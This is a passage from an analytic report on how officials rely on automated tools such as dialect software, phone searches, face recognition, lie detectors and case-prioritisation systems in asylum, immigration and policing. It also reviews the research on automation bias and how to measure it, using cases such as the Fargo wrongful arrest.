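Even with an 85% success rate, software can also flag more honest applicants than dishonest ones. Suppose 1,000 people say they are Syrian, 960 of them truthfully, and the software is right about 85% of each group. It produces a mismatch for 144 honest applicants and 34 dishonest ones, so about four in five mismatches fall on people telling the truth. The 4% share of dishonest applicants is invented, but it would have to be 15% for half of the mismatches to be correct.

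Even when the software identifies a dialect correctly, the result does not establish nationality. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan, and a Syrian Kurd may speak Arabic as a second language. Someone who grew up in one country and fled from another may sound like they come from either. The result may justify an official asking where an applicant went to school, but it would be a poor reason to disbelieve the answer.

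The BAMF also examines phones. Technicians connect the device to a computer, which copies the data and generates a report on the country codes of calls and contacts, the languages of messages, location data and some account names. An agency lawyer must approve the report before the official may use it. The inference is again the weak point, because a phone full of Turkish numbers may belong to a Syrian who spent three years in Istanbul or bought it second-hand there.

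*Invading Refugees' Phones* (Biselli and Beckmann, 2020), a study for the German civil rights organisation GFF, examined the agency's figures for 2018 and early 2019. More than half of the analyses yielded nothing usable. Most of the rest supported what applicants had said about themselves, and only about 2% of all analyses contradicted it. Supporters could fairly reply that the search helps honest applicants who have no papers. They could also argue that the prospect of a search deters false claims, but the figures cannot confirm this because nobody knows what people would have claimed otherwise. Any such benefit has to be weighed against the intrusion of searching thousands of people's private messages and contacts for so few contradictions.

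In February 2023, Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in favour of an Afghan woman who had sued the country's asylum agency, the BAMF. The agency had copied her phone data at registration without first considering less intrusive ways to establish her identity, such as the documents she had. The judgment restricted routine searches but did not forbid phone analysis, and parliament amended the statute in 2024.

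### Automated lie detection

iBorderCtrl, a research project that the European Union funded with about €4.5 million between 2016 and 2019, went further. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard while a webcam recorded their faces. Software analysed tiny facial movements and assigned a risk score, which a human guard could use to decide whom to question more closely. The partners ran trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

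There was little evidence that the lie detector worked. Its developers had tested it on 32 volunteers who played honest or deceptive travellers, and reported an accuracy of about 75%. That figure may not hold at a real border, because the volunteers risked nothing by lying and an honest refugee may be terrified. In 2019 the journalist Ludovica Jona tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border for *The Intercept* and answered truthfully, but it rated four of her 16 answers as lies. One traveller's results cannot establish an error rate, and the project never published a field test large enough to do so.

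Newer systems analyse words, and their effect on their users may matter as much as their accuracy. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in an experiment published in *iScience*. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained a classifier that could separate the two with about 67% accuracy. More than 2,000 other people then judged the statements, knowing that half were false.

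Without the software, judges called only 19% of statements false and were right 46% of the time. They seem to have been reluctant to accuse anyone. When every judge received a prediction, they called over a third of statements false. In another group, judges could choose whether to see a prediction, and only a minority did. When the prediction was "false", about 85% of those who had chosen to see it called the statement false.

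The software can be seen as improving judgements about weekend plans, since people had been accusing too few liars. Half of those statements were false by design, and a wrong accusation did little harm. In an asylum office, the share of false accounts is unknown, and a wrong accusation can send someone back to persecution. The participants were also not trained officials, who may start out far more suspicious. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prediction can make people less reluctant to accuse, but it gives only weak evidence of how large this effect would be in a real interview.

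A later test of general-purpose language models was not encouraging. In 12 experiments, Markowitz and Levine (2025) asked models to judge whether people were lying. In an interrogation setting, the models identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truthful statements, so their accuracy on lies alone would be misleading. In another setting, where people talked about their friends, the models tended to classify statements as truthful. More recent models may do better, but the result shows that a model's tendency to classify statements as lies can depend strongly on where it is used.

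### Testimonial injustice and inconsistent humans

In these encounters, prejudice can lead a hearer to believe a speaker less than the evidence warrants, a wrong that the philosopher Miranda Fricker named testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black man whom a white jury refuses to believe despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. Her definition requires prejudice, so a hearer who disbelieves an honest person through an innocent mistake has not committed this injustice, even if the consequences are just as bad.

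The dropped phrase in the trade unionist's summary is therefore a hard case. The omission does not reflect contempt for her, and the official may be fair-minded, so on Fricker's account she may have suffered only terrible bad luck. But if the official did not question the contradiction in her case and would have questioned it in a more familiar sort of applicant, then the official accepted the software's error out of prejudice. That would be selective adherence, and it would have affected the finding on her credibility.

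Prejudice may also enter earlier, when developers collect recordings. If they collect many of one dialect and few of another because nobody thought its speakers important, those speakers will face more false mismatches, even from officials who bear them no ill will. Elizabeth Anderson (2012) argued that institutions can commit epistemic injustice through their structure, even when no individual at the point of contact is prejudiced. This seems the better account of such cases, and it places responsibility on the people who chose and tested the system without requiring anyone to decide whether software can be prejudiced.

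Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that human credibility judgements are already bad. Baade and Gölz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Credibility Assessment in German Asylum Cases*, studied 236 court decisions and found that judges relied partly on applicants' conduct, a kind of evidence that researchers have thoroughly discredited. In Britain, by Tuckett's count, quality reviewers rated only 54% of asylum decisions satisfactory in the year to October 2025. In a separate exercise, 37 of 47 decisions to grant asylum lacked sufficient evidence, so not all the failures disadvantage applicants. Electronic Immigration Network reports that an audit by the UN refugee agency found the full basis of the claim unclear in 19 of 60 interviews, and that interviewers often left doubts about credibility unresolved.

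This reply refutes any argument that compares software with an ideal official. A good summary might well help a tired caseworker notice that two dates refer to two different arrests. But the summaries are based on the same interviews. If an interviewer cuts an applicant off, as inspectors saw happen, no summary can supply the missing answer, and a fluent paragraph may make the gap harder to see.

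Consistency also has a drawback, because a prompt that tends to drop qualifying phrases affects every applicant whose interview goes through it, whereas a harsh official affects only that official's cases. But once somebody has found the fault, the Home Office could correct the prompt in an afternoon, which is faster than it could correct the habits of hundreds of caseworkers. One way to look for such a fault would be to give officials the same transcripts with and without summaries and compare whom they believe. The pilot instead compared officials working on different cases.

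## How software comes to decide who is detained, removed or left alone

Officials who judge an asylum claim usually have weeks to correct a bad summary. A police or immigration officer who gets a face match on a phone may act on it within minutes, and the match concerns who the person is, a more basic question than whether they are credible. Other software suggests which immigration cases officials should pursue first, so it affects people whose identity nobody disputes.

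### How a face search works

An officer starts with a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe image. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that act as coordinates. Developers train the software so that photographs of the same person get nearby coordinates and photographs of different people get distant ones. The software compares the template with that of every photograph in a database, known as the gallery, and gives each pair a similarity score. Photographs that score above a threshold form a candidate list, and the officer decides whether any of them shows the person in the probe image.

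A passport gate makes only one comparison, between the traveller and the photograph in the passport. An error rate that is acceptable there can produce many false matches in a search of a large gallery. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, searching a gallery of 250 million photographs yields about 250 false candidates. The officer then has to pick the right person out of about 251 candidates, or reject them all if that person isn't in the gallery.

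This calculation assumes that the software lists everyone above the threshold and that the error rate holds for the probe image and gallery used. The rate rises when the probe is blurred or taken from an angle, and it is higher when the software compares people of the same sex, age and ethnic background. The threshold also has a large effect, as the table shows.

| False matches per comparison | 12 million photographs | 250 million photographs | 60 billion photographs |
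|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 12 | 250 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.12 | 2.5 | 600 |
| 1 in 4 billion | 0.003 | 0.06 | 15 |

The bottom row is close to what the best software achieves with good photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main official tests. In recent rounds, the top algorithms searched a database of about 12 million police mugshots and missed roughly one in a thousand of the people who were in it. NIST set the threshold so that three in every thousand searches for people who were not in the database returned a match, or about one false match in 4 billion comparisons.

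Face recognition error rates measured on mugshots, which are well lit and show the person facing the camera, do not carry over to stills from a shop's ceiling camera. In 2019, NIST found that in one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some demographic groups as for others, although the most accurate algorithms did much better. Many police systems use no strict similarity threshold and return the most similar faces even when the resemblance is poor, so a candidate list is not evidence that the culprit is on it.

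*Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a page by the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) about a court brief it joined, calls face search unreliable. An earlier brief in the same case called it "inherently" unreliable. That goes too far for the best software working from a clear photograph, but it fairly describes many of the searches police run.

### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people its agents stop. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which collects documents and press reports on US immigration policy, the agent takes a photograph and the app sends it to a face-matching service that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs for travellers. If that finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints to search another government database. People cannot refuse the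 scan, and the government keeps the images for 15 years even if they match nothing.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media in October 2025 that ICE officials had described an apparent match in the app as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. According to Thompson, they also said that an agent could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as an alien. The claim rests on his account of what officials told Congress, and ICE has not published such a rule. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, and two dozen other groups wrote to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to object, but their letter relied on the same 404 Media article and so does not confirm it independently.

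If Thompson's account is accurate, the policy relies far too heavily on a face match. The app can be right about someone's status only if it matches the photograph to the right record and that record is up to date. A man who entered on a student visa and later became a citizen could be correctly matched to a record that is ten years old. A citizen who has never left the country may have no photograph in the gallery, in which case any match is false. A birth certificate is useful evidence against both kinds of error.

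The government has said little in reply. CBP confirmed that agents use the app, but DHS told 404 Media that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Under a 2023 DHS directive, face recognition could not be the sole basis for enforcement action, and EPIC asked whether the directive still applied. According to the tracking project, WIRED later reviewed records showing that DHS had removed its department-wide limits on face recognition before approving the app. EPIC points out in its letter that CBP checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match at the border, so CBP, which built the app, seems more cautious than ICE about what a match proves.

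ICE had used Mobile Fortify in the field about 100,000 times by February 2026. An error rate of one in a thousand would mean about 100 wrong identifications. Nobody outside the government knows the actual rate, and only a few errors have become public. In an Oregon court case, an agent testified that two scans of the same detained woman had returned two different identities. EPIC's letter also cites a US citizen in Florida who, according to the authorities, could be deported based on "biometric confirmation of his identity", but it does not attribute that mistake to Mobile Fortify.

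In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago objected to the app as part of a wider lawsuit about immigration enforcement. The tracking project's entries, which run to June 2026, list no court ruling on whether agents may treat a match as conclusive. CBP has given local police who work with ICE a related app, Mobile Identify. After a scan, it displays an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let the person go. The officer formally makes the decision, but has little else to base it on.

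### The Fargo arrest

In spring 2025 a woman used a fake military identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from a bank in the Fargo area of North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar fraud and had access to Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition system. Its gallery holds over 60 billion images from websites and social media, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. The Clearview search pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

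The facial recognition search used the photograph on a fake identity card. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed their colleagues had also searched the surveillance pictures. A thief can put a stranger's face on a card, so the search could have matched the two photographs correctly and still named the wrong woman. Accuracy tests of the software would not detect this kind of mistake.

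A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, described such steps as "independent of AI". The pictures were new, but the detective looked at them only because the search had supplied Lipps's name, and a search for similar faces will naturally find people who look similar. Asking where she had been that week would have been a much better test, but nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. West Fargo's police had the same match and decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

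Police in Tennessee arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, and she left jail in North Dakota just before Christmas, a little over five months later. The match accounts for only part of that time. According to her complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she spent the first three and a half months in Tennessee while authorities there resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. In North Dakota she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

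The police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) shows how quickly the case collapsed once someone examined it. On 12 December, the woman's lawyer told the prosecutor about new evidence, including bank records placing her in Tennessee. A detective interviewed her on the 19th, and she was free within days. By 12 December she had already been in custody for 151 days, and Fargo's police say they had learned of this only a week earlier.

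Zibolski defended the arrest by saying a prosecutor and a judge had both reviewed it and found probable cause, the level of suspicion US law requires for an arrest. He later acknowledged errors and banned his officers from using other departments' face searches. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Fargo declined to comment, and her lawyer says she has received no formal retraction, according to Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*.

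### How a lead turns into evidence

Many police forces say that a face match is only an investigative lead. A policy template from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), for example, states that the search "does not by itself establish probable cause". This is sensible, but it works only if officers find evidence that does not derive from the match and tell the judge where the suspect's name came from.

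*Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, published by Biometric Update, reports that an officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested a man named Killinger after a facial recognition match and later testified that the match had required corroboration and that there was none. In the Tolbert case in Ohio, a face search returned photographs of several people, with a warning that the result was only a lead. According to NACDL, the detective then told the judge that police had "received an identification" and did not mention face recognition. The trial court suppressed the evidence from the resulting search warrant, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2025, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

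Such omissions weaken Zibolski's defence, because a judge reviewing a warrant usually sees only what the police have written. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Dillon, a Florida man, alleges that a detective left out the poor quality of the probe image and a licence-plate search that indicated Dillon's vehicles were not in the county. If these allegations are true, the judge had no way to notice what was wrong with the match.

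An honest officer who follows the policy can still get misleading corroboration from a photo line-up. A line-up depends on an innocent suspect looking no more like the culprit than the other people in it. A face search undermines this because it selects suspects for their resemblance to the culprit.

In an invented example, a suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty before the line-up, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time and an ordinary innocent one 10% of the time. A pick is then seven times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the probability of guilt to 64%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses would pick 50% of the time, the same pick raises it only to 26%. In both cases, the detective would write that an eyewitness had identified the suspect.

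In 2023, Detroit police mistakenly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a facial recognition search produced her name and the victim picked her photograph from a line-up. A federal judge called her arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit against the officer, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Detroit has since changed how it uses the technology.

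Officers who compare the faces themselves are not reliable either. An ACLU brief (2024) in Woodruff's case cites an experiment by David White and colleagues (2015), who gave participants candidate lists from a system for screening passport applications. The participants made errors on over half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

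In the most important ruling so far, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused on 6 November 2026 to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's wrongful-arrest lawsuit against the detective Ryan Kilmer. Osorio went to jail in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. The police allegedly had no evidence against him except a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, quotes the judge as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also found good reason to believe that a judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

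Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and at this stage the court had to assume that Osorio's factual claims were true. The district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but for now it denies Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. The ruling's practical effect will depend on what courts accept as corroboration. If a line-up built around the match is enough, police could satisfy the rule and still arrest people like Woodruff.

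Face recognition has been linked to over a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. That figure includes only known cases, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and the number of undiscovered cases.

### Accepting and rejecting recommendations in Britain

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases officials should work on and what they should do next. Chiusi (2026) calls the tool opaque in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group. The best public account comes from documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained through freedom of information requests and the *Guardian* reported on in November 2024. They indicate that the tool uses information such as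 health markers and criminal convictions, and that its recommendations can concern removal from the country.

According to the *Guardian*, the training manuals required officials who rejected a recommendation to tick boxes and write an explanation. Officials who agreed with it only had to click "accept" and confirm that other systems were up to date. The manuals are good evidence of how the screen worked in 2024, though the Home Office may have changed it since. They do not show how often officials accept bad recommendations. The department described IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool and said that a person considers each recommendation on its merits.

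There is a reasonable case for making officials explain rejections, since some will override good advice out of prejudice or habit. But the rule also makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. If accepting takes one minute and rejecting takes ten, an official who rejects four of 40 recommendations works for 76 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for accepting them all. As in the annotation experiment described earlier, the extra effort will probably lead people to accept some doubtful recommendations, especially under time pressure.

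The rule also distorts the records, because officials have to give reasons only when they reject the software's recommendation. Managers can challenge weak reasons for a rejection, but they have nothing to review when an official accepts, whether the official spent an hour on the file or three seconds. A lawyer who later disputes a removal may find no record of why the official agreed with the software. The Home Office could fix much of this by also requiring a short reason for each acceptance, or for a random sample of them if that would take too long.

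Even then, officials would explain only the recommendations they see. A person whose case IPIC ranks low may wait months without any official deciding that they should. The delay may suit someone who fears removal, but it is bad for someone who needs an answer to work or bring over a child.

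## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Records like IPIC's do not show whether an official checked a recommendation before accepting it. Psychologists therefore study automation bias by giving people a system that fails at planned moments and counting how often people go along with it. Both the method and the best-known results come from aviation.

### Pilots and students in the simulator

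In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported on a flight simulator study in which one engine was on fire and an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the other. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots shut down the wrong engine, although cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist.

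These percentages probably rest on very few people. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what seems to be their source, a simulation in which 12 airline crews tried two electronic checklists and a paper one. If four crews used each checklist, 75% means three crews and 25% means one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about a quarter of the time.

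Six years later, in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared. People's own accounts of why they followed a system are therefore weak evidence, including those of the Home Office interviewees who felt that AI summaries had not influenced them.

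The clearest numbers come from an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates monitored gauges and a map while keeping a simulated aircraft on course. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six false instructions. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

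Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that this disparity was cause for alarm about cockpit design. That is reasonable, but students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 in 100 compared with 84 without it. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would adopt such an aid and might never notice the new kind of mistake it introduced.

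In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka's team tested whether a second person reduces errors by having 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs. The pairs did no better, so a second signature on a decision may add less protection than it appears to. On average, participants made 1.85 of six possible omission errors and 3.25 of six possible commission errors. Teaching them about both kinds of error reduced average commission errors from 3.84 under ordinary instructions to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

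### Saving effort or trusting too much

One explanation for these errors is that people use the output to avoid the effort of looking. Another is that they trust the system more than its record warrants. If they have already seen the contrary evidence, people who were only saving effort should correct the error, while people who trust the system too much may still follow it.

Skitka tested this by removing the effort of checking. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, and each time they read how reliable each was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor also showed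 no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people fail to check.

This is weaker evidence for the effort explanation than it seems. The trust explanation depends on people misjudging how reliable a computer is, and telling them its exact reliability removes that misjudgement. The average for the aircraft scenario also combined students who favoured the computer with students who favoured the gauges. In the car and reactor scenarios, people favoured whichever source recommended acting. The false instructions in the flight simulator usually called for action too, so an urge to act may explain some of the obedience.

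The simulator provides better evidence for the effort explanation. Students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its false instructions. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues that supports the other explanation. Most people in it expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. An explanation of why the aid might err increased their trust, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Each explanation is probably right for some people and some tasks.

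### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues build on this difference by distinguishing weak from strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system without checking available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person looks at that evidence and follows the system anyway. Suppose a system flags a benefit claimant as living abroad, but the payroll file shows this month's wages from a job in Leeds. A caseworker who stops the payment without opening the file shows weak bias. If she reads the file and still records the claimant as living abroad, she shows strong bias.

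Their example of weak bias is an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs using simulated software. Wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% in the simpler cases, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed it. Their example of strong bias is a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts dropped their own view for the AI's, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse.

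The moral fault in weak bias is negligence, because the caseworker should have looked and someone else suffered when she did not. A person with strong bias does look, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that she fails in a duty to exercise judgement. Institutions keep a human in high-stakes decisions so that somebody weighs the reasons that apply to the particular case. The fact that the system is usually right is a reason to trust it, but it explains nothing about the claimant's own case. Jovchevski and colleagues add that strong bias can compromise the official's autonomy. A radiologist who is confident that a nodule is suspicious, but discharges the patient because the software marked it benign, has acted against her own judgement. They concede that she need not be acting against her judgement if she is unsure of her own assessment and trusts the software more.

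That concession leads to the main objection, that deferring to a better judge is rational. Suppose an official is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, the software is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they would disagree 34 times, and the software would be right in 27 of those. The official would be most accurate by always deferring to the software, although this would overturn seven of the official's correct judgements.

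Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, even if the user feels unsure. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers but still accepts its score for an applicant with an irregular income. This example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the score. The argument is weaker for the pathologists, who may have had no such reason. More of their changes did harm than good, which suggests misplaced trust, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

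The definition also excludes some cases that look like automation bias. Contrary evidence counts only if a person in that role could reasonably be expected to find and recognise it. An official who has ten minutes to read a 50-page transcript may therefore fall outside the definition, although this makes no difference to the applicant. The definition also excludes deference for self-protection, such as that of the Canadian judges and lawyers who said in a survey that they preferred using risk tools they considered unreliable because doing so reduced their own professional risk.

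### Four ways to measure reliance

The most direct measure of automation bias is the rate of accepting wrong advice. If 20 of a system's outputs are wrong and an official follows 12 of them, the rate is 60%. This is easier to measure in an experiment, where the researcher knows which outputs are wrong, than in an asylum office, which may never find out.

Researchers can also ask people to decide before they see the output and then count how often they switch to match it. An official who initially disagrees with 30 outputs and changes her mind about 12 has a switching rate of 40%. This measure leaves out cases where she already agreed, so it captures influence better than a count of agreements. But it doesn't show whether the changes corrected her mistakes or introduced new ones.

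For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk of reoffending at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 50%. The weight she gave the score is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and 1 means she adopted it. Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the score is. The measure is unreliable when the judge's first estimate is close to the score. A judge who begins at 58% and moves to 64% after seeing 60% has a weight of 3, and if she begins at exactly 60%, the formula divides by zero.

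Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates an official's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from a general readiness to override. It needs two rates: H, the share of wrong outputs that the official overrides, and F, the share of right outputs that the official overrides. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Then:

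discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher d′ means an official is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, and a higher c means the official is more reluctant to override them. In the table, three invented officials each review 100 yes-or-no outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Agreement with system | Final decisions right | d′ | c |
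|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 68% | 80 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 86% | 86 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Cleo | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Ben and Cleo accept wrong advice equally often, but Cleo is no better than chance at telling it from right advice. Ana and Ben are about equally good at spotting errors, but Ben is much more reluctant to act on a doubt. When the software is right 80% of the time, his reluctance leads to more right decisions. Ana catches 16 errors but introduces 16 new ones, so she makes as many right decisions as someone who accepts everything. Her pattern would still be preferable if a wrong acceptance meant deporting a refugee and a wrong override only meant a second interview.

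The agreement rate between reviewers and software is a poor measure of automation bias. If the software is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95% of the time, and an agreement rate of 60% would be worrying.

### What a fair test needs

A test of automation bias has to include wrong advice, because following correct advice is not an error. It also has to show participants evidence against the wrong advice, or they have no reason to reject it. Some participants should get the same advice from a human. People also defer to colleagues and experts, so without this comparison a researcher cannot tell whether it makes any difference that the advice comes from a machine.

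The early cockpit experiments compared automation with a paper checklist or with no aid, so they can show that automation produced new errors but not that people defer more to a machine than to a colleague. The comparison with a colleague is the useful one for an agency choosing between software and a second caseworker.

In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants studied another player's past choices and judged whether that player would cooperate with them. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group chose to cooperate, compared with 44% of those given advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice from an expert had no significant effect. This is good evidence that a machine label can override someone's own assessment, at least in a game. But a player's record is a much less certain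 guide than a gauge that never fails, so the advice did not contradict conclusive evidence.

### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

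In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures understate how often wrong advice led people to switch, because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, who would have scored about 50% by guessing. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The groups also took the test at different times, the public in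 2022 and the cadets three years later.

Neither group switched significantly more often for AI than for a human analyst, although differences between the conditions were significant in the full survey of 9,000 adults from which the public group came. The behaviour labelled automation bias in the study may therefore be largely a willingness to take advice from anyone. The cadets did distinguish between advisers by their record, switching nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way.

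The study also reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion, defined as rejecting correct AI advice, in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably far too high. The advice was right in about half the trials, so it would mean that people rejected correct advice roughly nine times in ten. The number of trials analysed is what one would expect if the analysis included people whose first answer was already correct. They had no reason to change their answer, so counting them as averse to the algorithm would be a mistake.

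### What strengthens the bias, and the opposite error

A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis. An app that tells a police officer to contact ICE about a detention recommends a specific action, so it carries the higher risk. Bias also tends to increase when the system doesn't show users how confident it is in each case.

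Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose software is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, so 5% of decisions are wrong. A better version is wrong in 2% of cases, but reviewers have relaxed and catch only a fifth of its errors, so 1.6% of decisions are wrong. The new version is clearly better overall, but when it gets a person's case wrong, the reviewer is less likely to notice.

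Evidence on other conditions is less consistent. Time pressure did not make the pathologists follow bad advice more often, but their estimates worsened more when they did. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong AI advice, whereas in the 1998 study more experienced pilots made more omission errors. Students whom Skitka's team held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability had not significantly changed the pilots' behaviour, perhaps because professional pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft.

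Algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. In the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system accepted its classification of friendly aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some displays were wrong, and three airmen died. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite error in 1988, when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and shot it down.

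Aversion to algorithms often begins when people see one make a mistake, and the same person can show both aversion and automation bias. A caseworker who has seen a fraud model flag an obviously honest claimant may dismiss its next ten flags, some of them correct, and still never open a file that the model did not flag.

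## Whether judges defer to risk scores

Criminal courts provide the best field evidence on deference to software. Some American judges have used risk scores for over twenty years, and court records often include the score, the judge's decision and what the defendant did next. Judges may hear from lawyers on both sides, so courts are probably better placed than benefits offices to catch a bad output.

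### What a score contains

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges in many American counties see at bail hearings, is essentially a checklist of nine factors. These include age, previous convictions and previous failures to appear in court, but not race or gender. The weighted factors produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation based on how much risk the county will tolerate, so two counties could make opposite recommendations about the same defendant.

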